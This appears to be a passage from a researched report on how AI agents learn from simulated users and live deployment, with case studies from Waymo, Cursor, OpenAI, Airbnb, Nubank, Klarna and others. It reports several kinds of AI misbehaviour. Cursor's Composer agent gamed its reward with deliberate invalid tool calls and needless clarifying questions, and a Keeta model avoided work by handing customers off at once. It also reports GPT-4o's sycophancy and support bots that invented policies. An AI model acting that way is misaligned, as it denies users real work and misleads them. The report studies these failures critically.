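The simplest approach is to tell the model to act more like a person. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people on the same tasks. But messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% among people, and the overall realism score dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues used a narrower instruction, to be less polite, which brought simulated results closer to those of some poorly represented groups.

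Simulated users work better when they are trained on real conversations than when a model is just told to play the part. Suh and colleagues told one model to play a user, and trained another copy of it on messages that people had written to chatbots. They then trained an assistant with each, using the same reward signal, and asked 283 people to compare the assistants. The one that had practised with the role-player earned higher rewards in training, but people preferred it to the untrained original only 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the one that had practised with the model trained on real messages 58% of the time. Larger role-playing models didn't produce better assistants, but a larger model trained on real messages did. These were small chat assistants without tools, so the size of the benefit may differ for an agent that issues refunds.

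Phan, Huynh and colleagues at Meta also used people's own accounts of why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply in *MIMESIS* (2026). They rewarded their simulated user for 13 realistic habits, such as changing the requirements midway or failing to answer a clarifying question. Agents that practised with it averaged 29.5 across eight simulated environments, compared with 26.1 for those that practised with GPT-5.5. When the researchers turned the simulated user's private reactions into coaching notes for the agent, the average rose to 31.1. The gains appeared with all nine unfamiliar simulated users they tested. None of the nine was a person, however, so the agents may partly have learned habits that suit language models.

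A simulated user also has to react sensibly to an agent unlike those in the records. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested this using conversations people had with a good shopping assistant and a bad one. Simulated users built from data adapted to unfamiliar behaviour more realistically than one given only instructions, but all still differed markedly from people.

Developers may not notice when a simulated user is bad. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault, such as approving broken work or favouring a particular agent. The measures adapted from each of four earlier studies detected at most six, and those from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but the researchers had also designed the faults. The conversations in the study were about making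 things such as web apps, which may have put measures designed for customer service at a disadvantage.

Another method needs no automatic grader or other reward signal. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), researchers at Meta and their colleagues had agents try alternatives to an expert's steps and learn from what happened next. An agent booking a flight might enter a date in the wrong format, see the booking tool reject it, and learn to predict the rejection. It could also learn from an explanation of why the expert's step worked better. The method improved agents' performance in eight test environments. But the agent still needs somewhere safe to try the alternatives, and mistakes such as refunding the wrong amount may produce no error message for it to learn from.

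### From simulation to real customers

Nubank used simulation to choose an agent's model and instructions, without training the model. Alcobaça and colleagues tried 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations about bank cards. They picked an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, improved its instructions, and tested it live against the existing model. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. In an earlier live test, an agent refined in simulation raised that share by 4.9 percentage points over its predecessor. Its satisfaction score, on a scale from −100 to 100, was 36.69 points higher.

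Those results come from real customers, but they don't show how much simulation contributed. The refined agent handled more kinds of request than its predecessor, and the live tests didn't include the versions that had done worse in simulation. Two of the researchers work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator.

The simulated customers at Nubank were useful even though they were far from realistic. Only 22% of them wrote 50 words or fewer in a conversation, compared with 89% of real customers. When Alcobaça and colleagues compared four earlier versions of the agent, the simulation ranked the best and worst correctly but reversed the middle two. It also used made-up replies in place of many of the bank's own systems, so it couldn't reveal delays or faults in them.

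At Keeta, simulation was a poorer guide. Jiang and colleagues tested six successive versions of their own model on 559 simulated cases. Each version also served real customers at the same time as the existing agent, which ran on GPT-5.4:

| Version | Simulated cases passed | Customer satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 93.0% | −4.6 points |
| 2 | 93.1% | −8.0 points |
| 3 | 94.6% | −4.9 points |
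| 4 | 95.3% | −3.1 points |
| 5 | 95.2% | +0.3 points |
| 6 | 94.1% | +1.7 points |

Version 4 passed the most simulated cases, but customers rated it below GPT-5.4. Version 6 passed fewer, yet customers rated it about the same as GPT-5.4, which had passed 96.8% of the cases. Few customers left ratings, and the differences for the last two versions aren't statistically significant. A separate review of the same simulated conversations showed progress that the pass rate didn't reflect. The share of conversations with confirmed faults fell from 6.4% for the first version to 2.0% for the last.

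Simulation can expose serious failures before they affect real customers, and it exposed one at Keeta. An experimental training method there produced a model that handed customers to a human in its first reply and passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases.

The support agent in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) was also tested live, but it can only retrieve information. None of these cases shows that an agent trained only in simulation can safely move real customers' money.

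Simulation may be more reliable for common behaviour that companies have recorded many times. *SimGym* (2026) describes simulated shoppers based on real traffic to online shops. Across 20 shops, the simulated shoppers' reactions to changes correlated strongly with how often real shoppers added items to their carts. A test took less than an hour instead of weeks.

### What nobody has observed yet

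Amodei and Barnett and colleagues expect varied practice to teach skills that carry over to new situations, so a simulation wouldn't need to include every case. Suppose a share u of live requests involves something the simulation lacked, and the agent errs at a rate e₁ on familiar requests and e₂ on unfamiliar ones. Its live error rate is

(1 − u)e₁ + u·e₂.

If 2% of requests are unfamiliar and the agent gets half of those wrong, its overall error rate is 1% even if it handles everything else perfectly. If broader practice cuts its errors on unfamiliar requests to 10%, the overall rate falls to 0.2%, even though nobody foresaw those requests. This is a good argument for varied simulation. But the airline can't use the simulator to measure the share of unfamiliar requests (u) or the agent's error rate on them (e₂), because these are the requests the simulator leaves out.

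When a strike closes an airport or passengers try a new kind of fraud, clerks can handle the first cases and developers can add them to the simulation, so the agent doesn't have to discover every missing case by making a mistake. But no records show how passengers respond to an offer no clerk has made, such as the free seat for bereaved passengers. A simulated passenger's response to that offer is a language model's prediction, so running a thousand simulated conversations would measure the model's predictions more precisely but teach the airline little more about its real passengers.

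Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend using simulation for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the conclusions. Simulation can also allow a larger first round of live service. In the earlier example, where losses are limited to €1,000 a week, cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% lets the airline raise the number of live requests from 200 to 1,000 a week. But if the 1% was measured in a simulator and the true rate is 2%, the airline will lose €2,000 a week. Starting with 500 requests would keep losses within the limit.

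## Where have systems learned from live experience, and what did it take?

Several companies have trained systems on live experience anyway, for work ranging from completing a line of code to driving passengers around San Francisco. The consequences of an error varied greatly among them. The companies also differed in how fast they got feedback, who caught the mistakes and how quickly they exposed more people to the system.

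### Driverless cars

Self-driving cars are the precedent in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. At first, a trained operator sits behind the wheel on a limited set of roads and takes over when the car seems about to make a mistake. Engineers then work out what the car would have done without the takeover, and whether it would have crashed. They improve the software and let the car drive in more places, where new problems arise. At this stage an error usually takes some of the operator's attention and some engineering time, so the car can make many errors. The operator does much the same job as the mentor in Plaut and colleagues' theory, except that the operator decides when to step in.

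It is much harder to know when to take the operator out. In 2016 two researchers at the policy institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher, a fleet must drive

ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109)

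miles, or about 275 million, without a single death. (The same rule gave 30,000 error-free tasks for the airline's agent.) A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. To measure the death rate to within 20%, they would need about 8.8 billion miles. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not prove driverless cars safe before their release. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, drove most of its miles after release. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in the company's first million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million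 driverless miles by the end of March 2026, and the company's safety page lists 271.3 million by the end of June.

Over those 271.3 million miles, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, or about three crashes instead of 58. For injuries of any kind, the reduction is 82%, or roughly 180 crashes instead of 1,020. Waymo's own researchers made the comparison, but they published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data.

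These results are strong evidence about injuries on city streets, but they don't yet answer RAND's question about deaths. Waymo acknowledges that its cars have driven too few miles to compare fatal crashes alone. The comparison also excludes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

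### What Waymo's cars learned late

A system that is safe on average can still make particular mistakes, and an update can add new ones. In August 2025 Waymo changed how its software predicted what other road users would do. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with NHTSA, the American road safety agency, the change unexpectedly caused cars that had stopped for a school bus to sometimes move forward while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The software had calculated that the cars were in the bus's way.

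Waymo had released the update widely by mid-September, and its monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. By then the cars had received 12 traffic citations but had hit nobody. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a year later the agency began investigating whether the fix had worked, because most known violations had happened after Waymo said it was in place.

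Freeway construction zones have been just as stubborn. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past closure signs into construction zones; Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes; Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
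| 16 June | Waymo starts installing new software |
| 25 June | The cars begin returning to freeways |

The cars made the same kind of error in the autumn. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, counts at least eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November, the day Waymo updated its software again. He writes that three cars entered closed lanes a few days after that update. But Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 on 5 November, the day before the update. So it is unclear whether the cars entered the closed lanes despite the update or before it.

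California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 19 November it filed two more recalls, one for closed lanes and one for hand signals from police officers. They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still working on a remedy.

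Waymo could stop driving on freeways and keep serving city streets, which limits the harm from a mistake. It can also respond to a single incident. On 20 April 2026 an empty car came to an impassable flooded stretch of road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. By the end of that day Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps for every affected car, while it was still developing a permanent remedy, as a letter from NHTSA confirms. No statistical test could have justified a change after one event, but the engineers could act without one because they understood what had gone wrong.

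### How well the comparison fits software agents

An airline's refund agent could learn faster than a self-driving car in some ways. A developer can run a hundred copies without buying a hundred vehicles. If each copy takes ten minutes per request, together they can handle 30,000 requests in 50 hours, provided enough passengers contact the airline. Many of the agent's mistakes are also reversible, and very few could kill anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor give safety as the main reason self-driving cars needed two decades, so a refund agent shouldn't need nearly as long.

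But lessons from driving in one city carry over to other cities more than lessons from working for one airline carry over to other airlines. A red light means the same thing in Phoenix and Austin, though Waymo's construction-zone errors took different forms in Phoenix and San Francisco. Two airlines may have opposite rules for a missed connection and use different booking software. Waymo also owns all the cars it recalled, so it could install the June software on the whole fleet in two weeks. A company that sells one agent to fifty airlines may have to check a fix against fifty sets of rules.

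Developers of self-driving cars also get better feedback than airlines would get from a customer-service agent. A collision is hard to miss, Waymo must report even minor ones to the government, and police records show roughly how often human drivers crash. An overpaid refund may go unnoticed, and most airlines would have to find out how often their own clerks make that mistake before they could compare an agent with them. So the comparison with cars probably exaggerates the danger of live learning in customer service and understates how much of the work each firm would have to repeat.

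### Cursor's code suggestions

Learning from live experience has been much easier for the coding tool Cursor. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next change, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trained Tab on whether programmers accepted its suggestions.

Suppose Cursor wants Tab to make a suggestion only if it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. It can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

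0.75p − 0.25(1 − p),

which is positive when p is above 0.25. This is the airline's break-even rule, L/(L + v), with a loss of 0.25 and a saving of 0.75. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, since it also depends on the size of the suggestion, but it works on the same principle. Tab never has to state its confidence. Training simply makes it more likely to stay silent in situations where programmers have tended to reject its suggestions.

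The method needs users' reactions to the current version of the model, because an older version would have made different suggestions. After each small adjustment, Cursor therefore has to release the new version and collect fresh data, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain came almost entirely from showing them fewer bad ones.

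Few other companies could copy this easily. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. At that rate, it receives 70,000 requests in about 15 seconds, although it doesn't show a suggestion for every one. A small airline would need nearly seven years to collect that many cases. A bad suggestion distracts the programmer for a moment and can't change the code unless the programmer accepts it, so Tab can try out different suggestions with almost no harm.

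### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does riskier work because it edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a similar loop in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

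In a comparison with live users, the training raised the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%, cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, and made replies 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, and the company is reporting on its own product, but it measured them on programmers' actual work.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. One was to make an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file, on tasks it was likely to fail. This worked because Cursor had originally thrown out any example that contained an invalid call. Suppose a success scored 1 and a failure scored −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt would score −0.6 on average, while an invalid call would score nothing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

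Composer's other shortcut was to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. It learned this because part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The shortcut looked more like good behaviour, since a good assistant does ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalize asking too often, and the share of replies with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward to stop it.

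An airline would have the same problem with hand-offs, in which an agent passes a case to a human worker. If the airline scored its agent only on the refunds the agent issued, the agent could protect its score by passing every difficult passenger to a clerk. Something similar happened at Keeta, where the experimental model handed customers to a human in its first reply.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make this gaming easier to catch. A model that cheats in simulation just gets a higher score, but real programmers notice when their work isn't getting done, so each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. They add that this works only if the reward captures what users really want. It didn't in the case of the clarifying questions, which the company discovered by watching the edit rate.

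### When users reward the wrong thing

In April 2025 OpenAI learned that users' reactions can be badly misleading. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter users and agree with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published the next month, OpenAI acknowledged that the chatbot had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

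OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after a reply. A thumbs-down often means that something has gone wrong, but people also tend to like replies that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the new signal, together with several other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked helpful when the company tested it separately.

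The combined update looked good in testing too. It did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update based on the other results. It later wrote that this was the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI reduced the worst of the behaviour by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. The withdrawal was quick because OpenAI had a working older model to go back to. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI couldn't take back advice that some of them had already followed.

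More feedback would not have helped, because users were rating the wrong replies highly. A trial with ten times as many users would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the update. A thumbs-up records how someone feels on reading a reply. Cursor measures whether an edit stays in the code, which takes longer but shows whether the programmer kept it during later work. A refund agent that learned from ratings at the end of each chat would have the same problem as ChatGPT.

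### Support agents that learn from live cases

Airbnb, the home rental company, took its feedback from support workers instead of customers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a trial with 40 workers who answered American customers by message. For each case, a language model searched the company's documents and drafted two replies. The worker then gave four kinds of feedback:

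1. which draft was better, and by how much
2. whether the worker used it, and why
3. whether the documents behind it were relevant
4. what information was missing, such as a policy that the model had not found

Airbnb collected feedback on more than 5,000 cases. A human reviewer and a language model checked it for contradictions, such as a worker preferring one draft but sending the other. Another filter removed 34.5% of the examples before Airbnb trained the model that writes replies. Retraining took weeks, down from three months.

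The trial also included a useful comparison. Airbnb trained one version of the system on the live feedback and another on labels that people had added to old records:

| Measure | Original system | Trained on old records | Trained on live feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant documents found | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correctness score | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |
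| Match with the sources a worker cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |

Training on old records alone, with no live customers involved, produced between two-fifths and three-fifths of the improvement on these four measures. Live feedback added the rest, although the test cases also came from the live system, which may have favoured the version trained on live feedback. Workers preferred the new system's drafts in 60% of comparisons and the original's in 33%, and they used its drafts 4.5% more often.

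Airbnb had a milder form of ChatGPT's problem. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on the drafts that workers clearly preferred, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its score for matching the right sources fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only the preferred drafts that workers had also used, helpfulness still improved, to 0.718, and the source-matching score rose to 0.137. As at Cursor, people's use of the output was a better guide than their preferences.

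The trial put customers at little risk because the model couldn't issue refunds and a worker read every draft before replying. That review was needed, since even the best correctness score, 0.882, suggests that about one draft in eight was still wrong. Each kind of feedback typically took a worker one to two minutes, so 11 cases a day would add up to about an hour, although Zhao and colleagues report that these workers stayed as productive as their peers. The trial was short and only in English, and the researchers warn that workers could tire of giving feedback.

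The workers also had hours to reply, which most chat services don't allow. In a separate experiment with about 2,000 cases, Zhao and colleagues tested whether workers could give the feedback after replying. The delay made almost no difference for the first three kinds of feedback. For missing information, the reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the answers workers gave immediately and 63.9% of those they gave later, presumably because people forget what they had to look up.

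Keeta went further and trained successive versions of its own model on live conversations. Satisfaction ratings for the early versions showed that some customers got worse service during this exploration. Airbnb mostly avoided this problem by putting a worker between the model and the customer.

### Learning without changing the weights

A company can also improve an agent without training it, by changing the text it reads or the software around it. Most teams that run agents don't change the model's weights. If a developer reads the conversation in which the agent moved the wrong Lisbon booking, they can see what happened. They can then add an instruction that if a passenger has two bookings to the same city, the agent must confirm the date before changing either. One error is enough because the developer understands why it happened, whereas reinforcement learning would need many scored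 attempts.

The agent can also keep notes. If a clerk explains that the airline waives change fees after a funeral, the agent can save this and read it the next time a bereaved passenger writes. Such notes would let the in-context learning that Amodei describes carry over between sessions. Airbnb's fourth kind of feedback could work the same way, since a missing policy can go straight into the documents the model searches.

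Notes can also mislead an agent, as the old conversations misled Pash's cryptocurrency agent and the outdated wiki misled Amazon's. Somebody has to check new notes and remove anything no longer true, or one wrong note can affect every later case.

Past failures can also serve as tests. The airline can save the two-booking case and run each new version of the agent on it before release. Each version needs many runs, because even 20 runs have only a 64% chance of including a failure if the agent fails 5% of the time (1 − 0.95^20). The test can keep an old mistake from returning unnoticed when the company changes the model or its instructions, though the agent doesn't learn from it. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its pre-release tests.

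These methods are fast, and a company can use them while it works on a permanent fix. OpenAI's new system prompt took effect before the old model was restored, and Waymo's weather limits came before its permanent flood remedy. But each instruction covers only the cases its author thought of. The rule about two bookings won't help when two passengers on the same flight share a name, whereas training on many kinds of mix-up might teach the agent to check identities in general. Instructions also accumulate, and Cuadron and colleagues found that agents lose track of them as conversations get longer.

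Retraining a single component is a compromise between the two. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes an internal assistant at the chip company NVIDIA that consists of several specialised parts. Its developers use feedback to improve particular parts without rebuilding the whole system.

Training may also help less when a company starts with a strong model. When Zhao and colleagues repeated their experiment with other models, the feedback raised the helpfulness score of a model with 3 billion weights from 0.373 to 0.636, but raised that of a model with 70 billion weights only from 0.632 to 0.644. The larger model did get better at citing the right sources. An airline that uses a leading model might therefore gain more from good instructions and tests than from training, at least until it has far more live cases than Airbnb collected.

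### What the successes had in common

| Case | Cost of an error | Time to feedback | Who caught mistakes | How exposure grew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | From a traffic citation to a death | Immediate for a crash, weeks for a pattern | Operators at first, then company monitoring, police and regulators | Over many years, from test drives to 15 cities |
| Cursor Tab | A moment's distraction | Seconds | The programmer | New versions several times a day |
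| Cursor Composer | A bad edit, usually reversible | Within an hour | The programmer, tests and monitoring | As often as every five hours, after tests |
| ChatGPT's update | Bad advice, sometimes acted on | Seconds for a rating, days for the pattern | Users and staff, after release | From a small trial to all users in two days |
| Airbnb | A draft that a worker rejects | Minutes to hours | The support worker | A trial with 40 workers |

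Learning was quickest where the system proposed something and a person decided whether to use it. At Cursor and Airbnb, people could reject bad suggestions, and the systems learned from what they accepted and rejected. Waymo is the exception. It removed the operator, but only after years of supervised driving, and it kept the ability to withdraw its cars from any kind of road where they drove badly.

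The companies also needed a way to detect when the reward had gone wrong. Cursor watched the edit rate, and Airbnb checked whether workers used the drafts they preferred. OpenAI's testers were uneasy, but the company had no measurement to support their concern. Reversing changes quickly helped in every case, though it helped Cursor's programmers, who could restore their code, more than people who had acted on ChatGPT's advice.

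An airline can create most of these conditions by having its agent draft refunds for clerks to approve. It would get feedback within minutes, and most errors would waste little more than the clerk's time. But once the agent is good enough to issue refunds alone, the airline loses the clerks' reviews, which are its best source of feedback. Waymo could fall back on its cars' sensors and compulsory crash reports, but an airline would have to keep paying clerks to check a random sample of refunds.

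## What happens when agents handle customer service?

Many companies now let agents reply to customers without a clerk reading each message first. Some of these agents only answer questions, such as how long a refund takes. Others can also replace a bank card, change a payment plan or pay the refund. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026 and found that 58% of those who use generative AI had used it to complete a task for them, such as placing an order or booking an appointment. That figure may include general tools such as ChatGPT as well as companies' own agents.

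An agent that can pay refunds needs stricter limits than one that can only explain them, because a wrong payment leaves the company's account before anyone can correct it. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits on agents at the digital bank Nubank. The agents follow step-by-step routines adapted from manuals for human staff. They must not tell a customer that an action is complete until the tool performing it has explicitly reported success.

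Nubank also designs its tools so that an agent can safely repeat a call. Suppose an agent requests a $180 refund and the connection fails before it gets a reply. It can't tell whether the payment went through, and if it tries again, the customer may receive $360. The company can prevent this by giving each refund a unique reference number and ignoring repeat requests with that number. An agent that only answers questions doesn't need this protection, because repeating an answer does no harm.

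A company can also restrict an agent to finding out what customers need and sending them to the right place. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that does this in a regulated industry. In testing, more than 90% of the customers it passed to a person needed one, and it passed on more than 90% of the customers who needed a person.

### Results with real customers

Some of the best published results come from Nubank, where Gupta and colleagues tested five agents on live customers, covering card delivery, debt, credit limits, card management and product questions. They measured satisfaction by net promoter score, the share of customers who would warmly recommend the service minus the share who are unhappy. Satisfaction rose in all five areas, and the share of customers served without a human rose in four. The card-delivery agent scored 37 points higher on satisfaction than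 earlier versions, and the share of cases it handled without a human was 29 percentage points higher.

In four of the five areas, customers rated the agents within about ten points of Nubank's expert staff. The gap was larger for debt, the hardest area. The comparison probably favours the agents, because they pass uncertain cases to the staff, who therefore get more of the difficult ones.

Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can raise an agent's satisfaction score by giving it less to do. Suppose 80 customers have easy problems and would give the agent an average score of 60, while 20 have hard problems and would give it an average of −40. If the agent serves all of them, its score is 40. If it sends the 20 hard cases to staff, its score rises to 60, although the agent has not improved. This can't explain the card-delivery agent's gains, because that agent also took on more of the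 work.

An experiment at Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, had more mixed results. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 647 service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of the workers to supervise an agent that handled standard requests, while they handled other chats themselves. The remaining workers handled all their chats without the agent.

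The agent made chats shorter and had little effect on how often customers came back with the same problem. But customers gave substantially lower ratings to the kinds of chat that the agent handled. These made up less than a tenth of all chats, and the workers who supervised the agent gave more attention to the rest. Across all chats, service became faster with no material change in quality.

Human help worked well when the agent couldn't solve a technical problem, but less well when the monitoring software called in a worker because the customer was already frustrated. With these frustrated customers, workers sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Workers who stepped in earlier, on their own judgement, did better. Alibaba paid workers for the number of these chats they completed, without the quality bonus they could earn on other chats, so they also had little financial reason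 to spend longer on an angry customer.

The agent in this experiment is more than two years old, so current models might get better ratings. Alibaba evidently considered the results good enough to give the agent to all its workers the day after the experiment ended.

### Customers who give up

Companies often judge a service agent by its containment rate, the share of conversations that end without being passed to a human employee. This rate can overstate how many problems the agent solves, because it also counts customers who give up or call back later. Suppose 1,000 passengers contact an airline's agent and 700 of the conversations end without a clerk. If the agent solved 500 of those passengers' problems, 80 passengers phoned the next day, and 120 gave up, the airline could report that its agent resolved 70% of cases when the true figure was 50%.

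The airline could improve this measure by leaving out anyone who returns with the same problem within a week. That would lower the figure to 62%, but still include the 120 who gave up. Making the "speak to a person" button harder to find would raise both figures. To find the 120, the airline has to compare what passengers wanted with what they got, or survey a random sample of them.

Repeat contacts are common even when people do most of the work. In the Taobao data, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within seven days. An agent could match the human staff's repeat-contact rate and still leave many customers without a solution.

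Surveys include some of the customers whom companies' own figures leave out. Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025) reports that nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it. In Qualtrics' *The future of customer service* (2026), a survey of 7,001 consumers in seven countries, AI agents tied for the highest friendliness score (4.41) but had the lowest score for understanding the problem (4.08). Understanding was also the quality most closely associated with whether the company had solved the problem. Qualtrics sells software for measuring customer experience, so it benefits when companies worry about these scores.

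Bad experiences can also put customers off for a long time. In Gartner's survey (2026), 49% of people said they would have been willing to use a company's chatbot, but only 7% had used one in their most recent contact. Only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. If an agent fails one new user in five and those users behave as the survey suggests, about 15% of new users will avoid it next time (0.2 × 0.73), even if the company has fixed it by then. Gartner recommends starting with a narrow set of problems that the agent reliably solves.

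### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, became the best-known example of a business replacing service staff with AI and then reversing the decision. According to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*, it stopped hiring anyone but engineers in December 2023. Its assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, soon handled two-thirds of customer requests, which Klarna said was equal to the work of 700 full-time staff. The company expected the assistant to improve its 2024 profit by $40 million.

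In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too heavily on cost had led to "lower quality", as CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* reports. Klarna began recruiting remote workers so that customers could always reach a human. It hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand workers it used through outside firms, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

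Klarna kept its assistant, though many headlines called the episode a failure of AI. Siemiatkowski said it was still handling about 1.3 million errands a month and that the company was giving it more work, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that by early 2026 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time staff. Klarna's results for the last quarter of 2025 showed that its revenue had grown 104% in three years while its operating expenses had fallen 8% and its headcount 49%. Those figures cover the whole company, so they don't show how much it saved on customer service or whether the quality of that service recovered.

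In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced that an AI voice bot would replace 45 customer service jobs. The next month it reversed the cuts and admitted that declaring the jobs redundant had been an "error", according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*. The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) reports that the bank had expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but calls rose and managers had to arrange overtime.

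Calls could have risen for reasons unrelated to the bot, so the case is weak evidence of how well the bot answered them. The bank erred by cutting staff based on a forecast. Waiting a few weeks to see whether calls fell would have cost it 45 people's wages for those weeks.

After the reversal, the bank cut about 300 more jobs, and in 2026 it announced about 120 further cuts, according to *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push* (Henderson, 2026). AI was not the direct cause of all of these cuts. Automation directly affected six of the 43 jobs going at the bank's subsidiary Bankwest. *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (The Queenslander, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the heads of Australia's four largest banks faced two days of questions in parliament about thousands of jobs lost to AI and to workers overseas.

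### Three chatbots that gave wrong advice

A chatbot that can't issue a refund can still promise one. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly across Canada after his grandmother died. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Air Canada refused to pay him the difference.

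In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled for Moffatt in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline had in effect argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held instead that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason Moffatt should have known to trust one part of the site over another. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

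The coding company Cursor had a similar problem in April 2025, when a fault began logging some programmers out as they switched between computers. When one of them asked customer support why, an AI bot replied that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. No such policy existed. The answer spread online, where people reasonably took it as an announcement to everyone, and some customers cancelled before a co-founder apologised and explained the mistake. Cursor said it would label its AI support replies from then on.

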